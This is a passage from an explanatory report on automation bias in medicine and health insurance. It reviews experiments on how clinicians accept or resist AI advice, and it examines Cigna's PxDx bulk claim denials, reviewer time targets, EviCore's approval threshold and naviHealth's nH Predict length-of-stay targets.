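One proposed cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment saw the recommendation on the same screen as the case, so many of them may never have formed their own view. An estimated stay of 16.6 days could have a similar effect on a physician who regards it as only a guide. The physician may ask whether there is a reason to depart from day 17 instead of asking how long this patient needs to stay.

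Another explanation is that accepting advice saves effort. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' explanation, developed from aviation research, that people with automated cues are less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a version of this with 2,784 people recruited online, who checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to mark the error.

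Overriding the algorithm only required looking up and entering a number, yet this very small effort changed what people accepted. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. Crowd workers have less at stake than clinicians and no professional training in the task, so the extra effort may influence clinicians more or less strongly, but clinicians also have to do more work to disagree than to agree.

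Beck and colleagues found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave their reasons for revising a reading after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, some had noticed a finding they had overlooked, and about as many trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason.

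People also trust human advice in this way. Gaube and colleagues (2021), whose work Sánchez also reviews, gave physicians identical wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general habit of deferring to advice.

Deference can also be reasonable. In Holstein and colleagues' model, a fully informed, rational person accepts the answers of a tool that is right more often than they are, even though some of them will be wrong. To demonstrate a bias, an experiment has to show that people disregard evidence they would otherwise have acted on. The aneurysm and eye-tracking experiments come closest, because the same readers judged the same images with and without the AI, and did better without it on the images it got wrong.

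How hard the advice is to check probably matters a great deal. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in mammography and colonoscopy because the clinician can inspect a marked spot in moments, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this as an explanation for the differences between studies, but it fits earlier research, reported by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, in which people deferred more when advice was harder to verify. A proposed end date for a nursing home stay is hard to check because the reviewer has to work through the therapy notes and nursing records, and even then the right date may be a matter of judgement.

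### Clinicians who barely listen

Other experiments found the opposite problem. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. The dermatologists gave a first answer on a scale from 0 to 100, saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. They knew the AI was about 80 percent accurate. It was wrong on five of the 24 images.

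Dermatologists whose first answer was wrong switched to the correct one only 10 percent of the time when the AI was right. Those whose first answer was right kept it 86 percent of the time when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65 percent, but the dermatologists would have scored 79 percent by copying the AI every time.

This is resistance to advice, which is different from skill at telling good advice from bad. The dermatologists gave up a right answer in 14 percent of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it, so they were, if anything, slightly easier to mislead than to correct. The scoring partly explains this. Küper and colleagues counted answers between 41 and 60 as incorrect, so a dermatologist who moved from 30 to 50 lost a right answer, while one who started on the wrong side had to cross the whole middle band to gain one. On the more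 sensitive measure of how far answers shifted, the dermatologists moved slightly further towards correct advice than towards wrong advice.

Physicians have also made poor use of a strong language model. Sánchez reports a 2024 trial led by Ethan Goh, in which 50 American physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76 percent for those with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the two groups took about the same time per case, 519 and 565 seconds on average. The trial did not establish why physicians using GPT-4 scored so far below the model alone. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression.

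In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain and asked four questions about risk and treatment. After each answer, the physicians either read a prepared GPT-4 response or questioned the model themselves, and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 percent among physicians who saw a white male patient, and from 63 to 80 percent among those who saw a Black female patient.

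Those physicians were willing to change their minds, but no group in the experiment received wrong advice, so we can't tell whether they would have resisted it. At first, only 12 percent of them chose to send the patient to the emergency department, which was the correct answer and the one GPT-4 gave. When the researchers repeated the question with versions of ChatGPT available in May 2024, it sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead. Physicians who were as receptive to that response would have had less reason to correct their mistake.

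The clearest example of reviewers catching dangerous advice comes from a simulated intensive care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 physicians examine a mannequin, read its chart and monitor, and set doses of fluid and a blood pressure drug. The physicians then saw an AI recommendation and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to administer it. Each physician saw six cases, two with unsafe recommendations.

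The physicians stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. Counting requests for a senior colleague's opinion raises the first figure to 92 percent. At rates of 83 and 29 percent, reviewers reduce the number of errors only if more than about 26 percent of recommendations are unsafe, which is close to the figure for Choudhury and colleagues' participants. But counting all errors equally is misleading, because a physician who stops a safe dose can prescribe another reasonable one, while an extreme dose could kill the patient.

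Several differences between the experiments could account for results this far apart:

- **How obvious the error was.** Festor and colleagues made the unsafe doses extreme, while Qazi and colleagues wanted errors that were subtle.
- **Whether the task was familiar.** The intensive care physicians and dermatologists were working in their own specialties. The nurses were judging diagnoses, which is usually a physician's job.
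- **Whether people had already committed themselves.** The dermatologists and the intensive care physicians each recorded a decision before they saw the AI's, so anchoring would have favoured their own answer.
- **What people believed about the tool.** Festor and colleagues told the physicians that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists had just seen it get ten cases right.

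The frequency of errors alone does not explain the pattern. Choudhury and colleagues' participants received wrong advice more than half the time and learned of each mistake immediately, yet they accepted far more of it than the intensive care physicians did. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most.

### What experience and explanations add

Experienced people are generally harder to mislead, partly because they rely less on advice even when it is correct. In Küper and colleagues' data, dermatologists with more years in practice relied less on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Those with more than five years' experience gained no more accuracy from it than those with less.

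Experience seems to have helped more in a study of X-ray reading. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones on images of fingers, hands, wrists and arms. Each participant saw three examinations from a pool of 21, and the AI had read 12 of the 21 correctly. When the AI was right, seeing its output raised students' accuracy by 13.0 percentage points and radiographers' by 14.7. When it was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and radiographers' by 4.3. The radiographers seem to have gained as much from good advice while losing less to bad advice. The evidence is thin because the losses were not statistically significant and over 40 percent of participants viewed the images on a phone.

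Experience may protect people less against errors of omission. The experienced screening readers in the eye-tracking study still missed most of the cancers that the AI had missed. In the intensive care simulation, senior physicians stopped unsafe recommendations about as often as junior ones (83 percent compared with 79), but the juniors were much more likely to ask for a second opinion. A researcher playing a bedside nurse later tried to change each physician's mind in one of the unsafe cases, and two physicians, both junior, gave in.

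Designers often add explanations to help users see when the software is wrong, but the results so far are mixed and mostly discouraging. Rainey and colleagues showed participants a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the AI. On examinations with a real abnormality, accuracy fell from 66 to 58 percent after participants saw the heatmap, then rose to 72 percent once they saw the AI's answer. The answer came with a confidence figure, but a high figure did not guarantee that the answer was correct. One wrong answer had a confidence figure of 99.3 percent.

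Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations helped clinicians notice that a model was systematically biased. Festor and colleagues write that explanations did not help physicians identify biased models in earlier experiments. Their own eye-tracking data suggest why. The 19 physicians whose gaze they could record looked at the AI screen about 37 percent more often when the recommendation was unsafe, but they did not look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the patient's chart or monitor. They apparently recognised a bad dose by comparing it with what they already thought, so explanations added little.

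By contrast, *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation* found that explanations helped. Six breast radiologists reviewed 200 mammograms, some with AI output that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Without explanations, the radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1 percent of those cases and anchoring in 33.9 percent. Highlighting the relevant part of the image cut both to about 17 percent, perhaps because a highlighted area is easy to check. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can also raise trust without making anyone better at spotting errors, and a fluent paragraph justifying a discharge date could plausibly do that.

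### Old models and planted errors

Most of the advice in these experiments came from the researchers themselves or from models that are now old.

| Experiment | Data collected | Source of the advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainey and colleagues | 2021 | Image classifier trained for the study | 9 of 21 |
| Küper and colleagues | 2023 | Set by the researchers | 5 of 24 |
| Goh and colleagues | 2023 | GPT-4 | None planted |
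| Qazi and colleagues | 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, with errors inserted | 3 of 6 |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 2025 | Text drafted with GPT-4 | 11 of 21 |
| Festor and colleagues | Published 2025 | Set by the researchers | 2 of 6 |

The model's age matters most in studies that used its real answers, such as Goh's trials, which cannot show how much physicians would gain from a current model or lose by ignoring one. It matters less where researchers wrote the errors themselves, because those experiments test how people respond to a given mistake. A follow-up by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, switched to ChatGPT-5.1 but again planted errors in three of six cases.

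Planted errors are far more frequent than the errors of a good clinical tool, so these figures are not estimates of how many patients come to harm. But they may understate how readily people accept each error. A clinician whose software is wrong once a month has much less reason to stay alert than a participant who meets a wrong suggestion every second or third case. Rare errors made reading not worth the effort in the worked example for the same reason.

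Participants also knew that no patient would suffer. That removed the main reason to take care over a case, so clinicians could look more careless than they are at work. Still, evidence from practice suggests that clinicians also accept wrong advice when treating real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly interpreted as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

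None of the experiments on clinicians varied what participants would lose by disagreeing. Some participants accepted wrong advice even though none had a productivity target, a supervisor who reviewed overrides or a reason to fear a lawsuit. Beck and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of making overrides more burdensome, by requiring participants who disagreed to enter a corrected number.

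## How time per case limits what a reviewer can check

The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had about 12 minutes for each written case. An insurer's physician may have about four minutes for a real case. If reading the file is the only way to find a reason to disagree, a reviewer who has no time to read it will agree by default. This can happen even if the reviewer has no bias towards the software and would lose nothing by overriding it.

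Suppose a reviewer has to clear 120 files in an eight-hour day, or one every four minutes. If a proper reading takes 12 minutes, the reviewer can read 40 files and has to sign the other 80 unread. A reviewer who catches every error in the files they read still misses two-thirds of all errors, and one who catches half of them misses five-sixths. Skimming all 120 might catch more of the blatant errors, such as a wrong name, but fewer of those that take a close reading of the therapy notes to find.

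Professional conscience offers less protection against a shortage of time than against the cost of overriding the algorithm. A nurse who feels strongly about wrongful denials has good reason to read every file, but has no extra time to do it.

Too little review time harms patients mainly when the insurer denies requests that nobody has read. If the insurer instead paid for every request its reviewers couldn't get to, it would bear the cost of a heavy caseload.

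### How Cigna's doctors signed 300,000 denials

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum, a news service, obtained internal records of a system that left physicians almost no time per case. Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, calls it PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It operates after treatment, when the doctor's office sends a bill:

1. The bill carries one code for the procedure and another for the patient's diagnosis.
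2. Software compares them with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers that procedure medically necessary.
3. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they don't match, the claim goes to a medical director in a batch of proposed denials.
5. The medical director signs the batch electronically, and Cigna tells each patient by letter that the procedure was not medically necessary.

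Former Cigna doctors said they signed without opening the files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one told the reporters. The internal records show a slower average of 1.2 seconds per claim, or one minute for 50.

At that average, the denials Cigna's doctors signed in two months of 2022 took about 100 hours of physician time. The table compares this with the time needed at four minutes per claim, the amount Cigna allowed that year for a prior authorization request.

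| Who signed | Denials | Time at 1.2 seconds each | Time at 4 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical directors, two months | More than 300,000 | 100 hours | 20,000 hours |
| One medical director, two months | 121,000 | 40 hours | 8,067 hours |
| The same medical director, one month | About 60,000 | 20 hours | 4,000 hours |

Twenty thousand hours is two months' work for about 60 full-time doctors. Cigna had somewhat more than 70 medical directors on its monthly performance spreadsheet, so reading these files would have occupied nearly all of them. A bill for a blood test is simpler than a request for surgery, but even one minute per claim would have occupied about 15 doctors full time.

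Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. The system exists because manual review is expensive. Former executives said that denying a claim the usual way, with review by a nurse and then a physician, can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests themselves. Cigna therefore used to pay such bills without reviewing them.

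In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to its PxDx list. A company presentation described the existing practice as "Pay for all conditions without review." Officials estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a proper review costs a few hundred dollars, reading each file would cost more than the denial saved. Cigna added the test. Its doctors did not read the files before or after the change, but the default for claims with the wrong diagnosis went from payment to denial.

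Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside physician read the records and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

The second Cigna doctor's letter referred to the records, so more time with a file doesn't guarantee a better decision. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* argues that the case is a poor illustration of the problem, but accepts that insurers deny claims they should pay.

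Few patients pursue a denial as far as van Terheyden did. Cigna estimated in one document that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have stood without an appeal, although some doctors' offices may have sent the bill again with a different code.

### Cigna's defence

When ProPublica asked whether PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna called the description incorrect but gave no details. In a later press release, Cigna (2023) said the process speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests. Cigna argued that the process denies nobody care because it takes place after treatment, and that doctors in its network should not bill patients for the unpaid amount. In a longer statement, Cigna added that the software automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it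 checks, that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and that medical directors review claims whose codes don't match.

These points are a partial answer to the criticism. PxDx did not stop anyone from having a test, and the sums were small compared with the cost of a nursing home stay. Some mismatches are surely clerical mistakes that a doctor's office can fix in minutes. If the 94 percent figure also held in early 2022, the software checked about 5 million claims in those two months, and most doctors were paid faster as a result.

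Cigna has not explained what a physician can review in 1.2 seconds. A company could reasonably treat a code mismatch as a billing error and return the claim without involving a physician. But van Terheyden's letter gave a medical reason and carried a medical director's signature, which implies that someone had used medical judgement. The 94 percent figure measures how often codes match, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining denials were right.

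Cigna also stresses that PxDx simply matches codes and doesn't use artificial intelligence. That makes little difference to the patient, because a fixed list can decide a case as conclusively as a learned model if nobody checks its output.

A physician could test the system by checking a random sample of the mismatched claims against the patients' records. Appeal results would be weaker but still useful evidence. According to ProPublica, a House committee asked Cigna how many claims it had denied through PxDx and how often patients appealed and won. Cigna later gave the committee some information about the process. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* reports that Cigna has asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over PxDx.

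### Four minutes for a prior authorization

PxDx covered cheap procedures, but time limits also applied to decisions about expensive care. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the work of Debby Day, a Cigna medical director from 2005 to 2022. Cigna's nurses could approve requests themselves, but they sent any request they wanted to deny or were unsure about to a medical director. Proposed denials therefore came from nurses instead of software, but a medical director still had to read the file to find a reason to reject a proposed denial.

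Day found several such reasons. In one file, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient when her newborn needed the epilepsy evaluation. In another, a nurse proposed denying a neck ultrasound for a patient with an injured hip. Day also received an appeal over a test that Cigna had refused to a patient who supposedly had a sexually transmitted disease but actually had toenail fungus. Each proposal may have looked sensible to someone who read only the nurse's summary.

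Cigna assigned each type of case a "handle time". In early 2022 it was four minutes for a prior authorization, two to five minutes for most drug requests and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision. Cigna said these were the average times its medical directors took, but Day and others understood them as maximums.

Cigna also circulated a monthly spreadsheet that let medical directors compare their output. Rucker and Armstrong worked out a formula for its main score, which multiplies the number of cases by their handle times and divides the result by the hours worked. The formula reproduced the scores of 87 percent of the doctors and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the others.

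Under this formula, a doctor who spends ten minutes on each prior authorization reviews six an hour and scores 40 percent. A score of 70 percent requires 10.5 an hour, or less than six minutes each. In October 2020, Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required her to reach 70 percent, slightly below the median for medical directors, and warned that she could lose her job if she failed. She refused to change how she worked and retired in 2022.

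The score rose with every case a doctor closed, whether or not the decision was right. Day said that she and others asked how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions and that nobody would tell them. Without that figure, a manager could see that a doctor was slow but not whether the extra minutes prevented errors.

Cigna called Day a "disgruntled former employee" and said it does not allow doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's proposal. It said the spreadsheet was used mainly to plan staffing, the reporters' copy was inaccurate, and pay did not depend on handle times or denials. But in a 2019 email, Day's manager described the volume of cases on the spreadsheet as one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna also acknowledged that managers might use the figure to discuss a doctor whose numbers were far from those of colleagues.

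Cigna and its former doctors disagree about whether it is faster to approve or deny. The company argues that time pressure would favour patients, since a denial requires a closer look at the records, a letter and perhaps a phone call. Two former medical directors, including Day, said that denying was quicker because the nurse had already drafted the wording. They called this "click and close", a term Cigna said it had never heard.

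Under time pressure, reviewers are more likely to choose whichever answer takes less work. If the nurse supplies a finished denial, a doctor who disagrees has to find the evidence and justify paying. To remove this effect, a company could have nurses prepare the facts of a case without proposing an outcome. Nobody has published figures showing how often Cigna's fastest doctors were wrong, so Day's account is much stronger evidence of time pressure than of harm.

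### The threshold at EviCore

Software can also affect denials by selecting which requests a person sees. EviCore, which Cigna owns, handles prior authorization for more than 100 insurers. ProPublica reports that EviCore's algorithm scores each request by its chance of approval, such as 75 or 95 percent. The algorithm approves requests that score above a threshold and sends the rest to nurses and doctors. It cannot deny a request, and only a doctor can issue a final denial.

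Five former employees said that EviCore could adjust the threshold, which some insiders called "the dial", to send more requests to review. To see why adjusting the threshold changes the number of denials, suppose 1,000 requests arrive and reviewers decide them as the scores predict.

| Chance of approval | Requests | Share that reviewers deny if they see them |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 600 | Not reviewed at either threshold |
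| 75% to just under 95% | 250 | 10% |
| Below 75% | 150 | 40% |

With the threshold at 75 percent, reviewers see 150 requests and deny 60. With the threshold at 95 percent, they see 400 and deny 85. Denials rise by 42 percent, although every reviewer would decide each file as before. The share of reviewed requests they deny falls from 40 to 21 percent, so an auditor might think the reviewers had become more lenient.

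The higher threshold also gives reviewers more work. If they have 25 hours for these requests, the time per file drops from ten minutes to less than four. Reviewers who then stop reading some files will decide those files differently, which could move the number of denials further from 85 in either direction.

When a patient's request would otherwise have been approved automatically, human review can only delay coverage or lead to a denial. Review may still be worthwhile if the treatment is useless or dangerous. Insurers cite studies in which 20 to 45 percent of spending on some treatments was wasteful or ineffective, and a former EviCore account executive said that people can notice grey areas that the algorithm misses.

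The more serious objection is that EviCore reportedly moved the threshold for reasons unrelated to whether the algorithm had been approving the wrong requests. Former employees said the company sent more cases to review when it needed to show clients larger savings, and fewer when doctors or employers complained. Under some contracts, EviCore also keeps part or all of the money left over when spending on a type of care falls below an agreed amount.

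Cigna replied on EviCore's behalf that it uses algorithms only to speed up approval of appropriate care, and that the teams who develop the algorithm and deal with clients work separately from reviewers. Both statements could be true even if the former employees are right, because a reviewer who knows nothing about the contracts will still issue more denials if more doubtful files arrive.

The published denial rates are not enough to determine how EviCore's threshold affects denials. In Arkansas, EviCore has denied almost 20 percent of requests in full or in part since 2021, compared with about 7 percent across Medicare Advantage in 2022. But EviCore specialises in expensive procedures, where insurers may expect more unnecessary requests. In Vermont, its quarterly denial rate for heart scans varied between 6.1 and almost 15 percent. Changes in the threshold or in what doctors requested could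 cause such swings. A dated record of the threshold, compared with monthly denials, would be far better evidence.

Gail Miller, a specialist in high-risk pregnancy who worked as a reviewer at EviCore for nine months, said her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, or one every four minutes, often on requests outside her field.

Some of these decisions are hard even for specialists. EviCore twice refused to approve a heart catheter examination for John Cupp, a 61-year-old Ohio welder, and later approved a cheaper stress test. He had the test and died of cardiac arrest the next day. ProPublica asked four cardiology experts about the case. Three considered the catheter examination appropriate, and one would have chosen the stress test. A reviewer with four minutes could easily follow the company's guidelines without noticing that specialists might disagree about the case.

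Insurers still rely on the distinction between approving and denying. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* quotes UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, as telling reporters in July 2026 that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and so has an interest in the dispute, accepts that this is technically true but objects that the software decides "which cases enter the denial risk pathway".

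### What insurers report about current practice

The broadest recent figures come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of state insurance regulators. Sixteen states questioned insurers for NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, with replies due in January 2025. Of the 93 insurers that answered, 84 percent said they used AI somewhere in their business. Humphreys (2025) breaks down AI use in prior authorization by type of plan in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*.

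| Type of plan | Insurers selling it | AI to review requests for approval | AI to review requests for denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 76 | 52 | 9 |
| Small employer | 67 | 47 | 7 |
| Large employer | 66 | 45 | 5 |
| Student | 18 | 14 | 2 |

The counts include insurers that were only planning or exploring such a use. For individual plans, 29 insurers were already using AI for approvals and four were using it for denials. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance*, a March 2026 briefing for state legislators, still relied on this survey, so newer figures of this kind are probably scarce.

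The gap between the last two columns is weak evidence of how much software influences denials. An insurer with a threshold like EviCore's could report using AI only for approvals. One insurer explained that its model would only approve requests or send them to a person. The survey excluded software that applies fixed rules, so a company with a system like PxDx could truthfully report using no AI. It also did not cover Medicare Advantage, where naviHealth's case managers had their heavy caseloads.

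In the same survey, 54 of 84 insurers said none of their algorithms acted without human intervention. The answer covers every part of the business, from marketing to fraud detection, and doesn't show how long people spend on each case.

Insurers want software to approve many more requests. In August 2025, they told regulators they hoped to raise the share of complete requests approved within minutes from about 20 percent to 80 percent in 2027, according to Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025). That would spare many patients a wait. Speaking about PxDx, Cigna told PBS that automation gives medical directors time for more complex reviews.

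Whether reviewers get that time depends on how their employer sets their targets. Suppose reviewers handle 60 easy requests that take two minutes each and 20 hard ones that take ten, for an average of four minutes. If software then approves the easy requests, every remaining case needs ten minutes. If the target stays at four minutes, reviewers can't meet it and still check each case carefully. An insurer could also use the savings to employ fewer reviewers.

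Public figures on review time are much scarcer than those on software. The times for Cigna come from leaked records from 2022, and Miller's account of EviCore is older still. No insurer appears to have published comparable figures for 2025 or 2026. Since October 2025, Maryland has required insurers to report whether they used AI, an algorithm or another software tool in making each denial, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Updates to Carrier Reporting Form for Adverse Decisions and Grievances*. The new item does not record how long a physician spent on the case. The regulator scheduled its first report with the software information for December 2026, according to the agenda of its *Workgroup to Study the Rise in Adverse Decisions* (2026).

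Insurers can measure how long reviewers spend on each case. One company told the NAIC that it monitors the timing of decisions to detect possible automation bias among staff who rely on AI. Cigna's spreadsheet drew attention to doctors who took too long, but the same kind of data can identify those who sign too quickly to have read anything.

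## How performance targets and discipline turn a prediction into a decision

Cigna used a spreadsheet to score medical directors, mainly on how many cases they closed. naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages nursing home stays, also scored its case managers on how closely their patients' stays matched the software's predictions. Overriding the software could therefore lower a case manager's rating even if it took no extra time.

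Ross and Herman obtained internal documents that set out this target. Former employees, most of them anonymous, described how managers enforced it. UnitedHealth disputes much of what they said, and in February 2026 two naviHealth managers described the company's procedures in sworn declarations. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, naviHealth became Home & Community Care in 2024, but the court filings still use the old name.

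### What nH Predict calculates

A case manager using nH Predict enters the patient's diagnosis and other medical problems and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon, whether the patient can read and understand a newspaper, and how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The software then searches its database of 6 million earlier patients for similar people.

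Within minutes, it produces a report. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the report estimates how long the patient will stay in the nursing home, how much therapy they will need, how much function they may regain and how likely they are to return to hospital. It also covers the help they will need after discharge and where similar patients went next.

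Most of this is useful for planning. If a family learns in the first week that a patient will probably need a wheelchair ramp, they have time to install one. The estimated length of stay is harder to interpret, because it reflects when similar patients left, which may not be when they were well enough to leave. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that stays also depend on family support, the patient's home and what the patient can afford. Some earlier patients may have gone home because their money or insurance ran out.

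naviHealth said the database includes other Medicare Advantage members but would not give its exact sources. If the company adds patients whose payment ended on the predicted date, the software will partly learn from its own earlier predictions. Holding stays to the prediction would also make the tool look more accurate, since predicted and actual stays would match more often. As of 2023, naviHealth had published no study of how well the tool performs. A simple comparison of predicted and actual stays could not settle the question anyway.

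### From prediction to denial

Dolores Millam broke her leg in the summer of 2020 and entered a Wisconsin nursing home on August 3. Her doctor had ordered her to keep weight off the leg for at least six weeks. An algorithm used by her insurer, UnitedHealthcare, predicted a 15-day stay.

A prediction like this first affects when a case manager reviews whether care should end. UnitedHealth Group says that case managers use nH Predict to help choose when to collect the nursing home's records and review the case, but that they set the schedule using their own clinical judgement. Ross and Herman reported a stricter practice, in which naviHealth told case managers to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date predicted. On either account, the software influences how long care continues before a review. A patient first reviewed on day 25 instead of day 14 gets 11 more days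 of care before having to show that they still qualify.

A training document also told case managers to discuss the prediction twice with the patient and the nursing home's clinicians. They had to mention the tentative discharge date on the first visit, so that a denial would not come as a surprise, and again 24 to 48 hours before the denial. Managers audited the records of these conversations.

At the review, the case manager can authorise more days or refer the case to a medical director. If the medical director denies further care, the patient receives the notice that starts the fast appeal.

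Millam learned that payment had ended a couple of days after the predicted date, at 4 p.m. on a Friday. Nursing home staff were still moving her with a mechanical lift, and she needed help to dress and eat. She lost appeals to her insurer and then to an independent organization. She had already gone home with a bill of almost $40,000 when, in November 2020, a judge found that she had still been "a safety risk" and ordered the insurer to pay in full.

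The records document the prediction, the denial and the judge's ruling, but not whether the physician followed the prediction. UnitedHealthcare declined to discuss the case, citing privacy rules. The independent organization had no discharge target but still agreed that care should end, so a reviewer could evidently reach that conclusion without pressure from naviHealth.

### The 3 percent and 1 percent targets

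For 2022, naviHealth set case managers a goal of keeping nursing home stays within 3 percent of the length nH Predict projected. For 2023, it narrowed the goal to less than 1 percent. Both figures come from internal documents. A naviHealth spokesperson acknowledged the 1 percent target but disputed how the company used it.

naviHealth calculated the percentage across all of a case manager's patients. If the software projected 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them. The table shows how many extra days the targets allowed on lists of different sizes. The second row combines the 27 patients on one case manager's list with the 17 days predicted for one of them, so it is only an illustration. The third row assumes that the same list turns over every 17 days for a year.

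| Patients | Projected days | Extra days at 3% | Extra days at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 patients, 10 days each | 100 | 3 | 1 |
| 27 patients, 17 days each | 459 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| 580 patients, 17 days each | 9,860 | 296 | 99 |

In the ten-patient example, one patient who needs five more days uses five times the 1 percent allowance. The case manager can then meet the target only if other patients leave a total of four days early. On the list of 27, five extra days slightly exceed the allowance, so a single case of pneumonia could make the case manager miss the target.

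Patients on the same list in effect share an allowance. Extending one patient's stay may put the case manager's target out of reach, but this is less likely if several others have gone home early. Two patients with identical needs could therefore meet different resistance to an extension because of who else is on the list.

A case manager who authorises exactly what each patient needs could also miss the target by chance. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but patients' actual needs vary around them with a standard deviation of five days. Across 27 patients, the standard deviation of the total is 5 × √27, or about 26 days. The case manager would exceed the 1 percent allowance about 43 percent of the time and the 3 percent allowance about 30 percent of the time.

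Over a year, most of this variation cancels out. With 580 patients, the same case manager would miss the 1 percent target about one year in five and almost always meet the 3 percent target. This assumes the predictions are right on average. If they averaged one day too short for this case manager's patients, stays would exceed the projection by 5.9 percent, and the case manager would almost always miss both targets without doing anything wrong. This could easily happen to someone who covers unusually sick patients.

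The change from 3 to 1 percent may be smaller than it looks. According to the 2023 document, the calculation included "short stays", the stays of patients who soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them. If a patient with a 17-day prediction goes back to hospital on day 7, the ten unused days could offset two five-day extensions for other patients. Counting short stays would then make the target easier to meet, but it would also let a patient's return to hospital improve the case manager's score.

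In the earlier model, a flat penalty for every override did more damage than a penalty for mistaken ones. A target that counts every extra day resembles the flat penalty because it counts needed and unneeded days equally. The target also gives case managers less reason to look for evidence supporting a longer stay.

naviHealth's reply bears directly on this point. The spokesperson said the 1 percent figure came from company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. If a case manager missed it, supervisors would look into the possible reasons, and they would not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee by it alone. A supervisor who excused every justified extension would remove most of the override cost. The main dispute is therefore over what supervisors did when someone missed the target.

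### What former employees described

Former case managers told Ross and Herman that supervisors focused closely on the length-of-stay figure and that they could lose their jobs for missing the target. Of the three people interviewed about the targets, only Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, let the reporters use her name. She said her supervisor told her to stay under 3 percent and later under 1 percent.

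naviHealth fired Lynch in the spring of 2023. By her account, the company did so because she had failed to meet performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and had missed deadlines for filing documents. She blamed the late paperwork on her caseload. The company had put her on a performance plan first and given her chances to improve. Her dismissal is therefore weak evidence that the length-of-stay target alone could cost someone a job, though it does suggest that the target counted.

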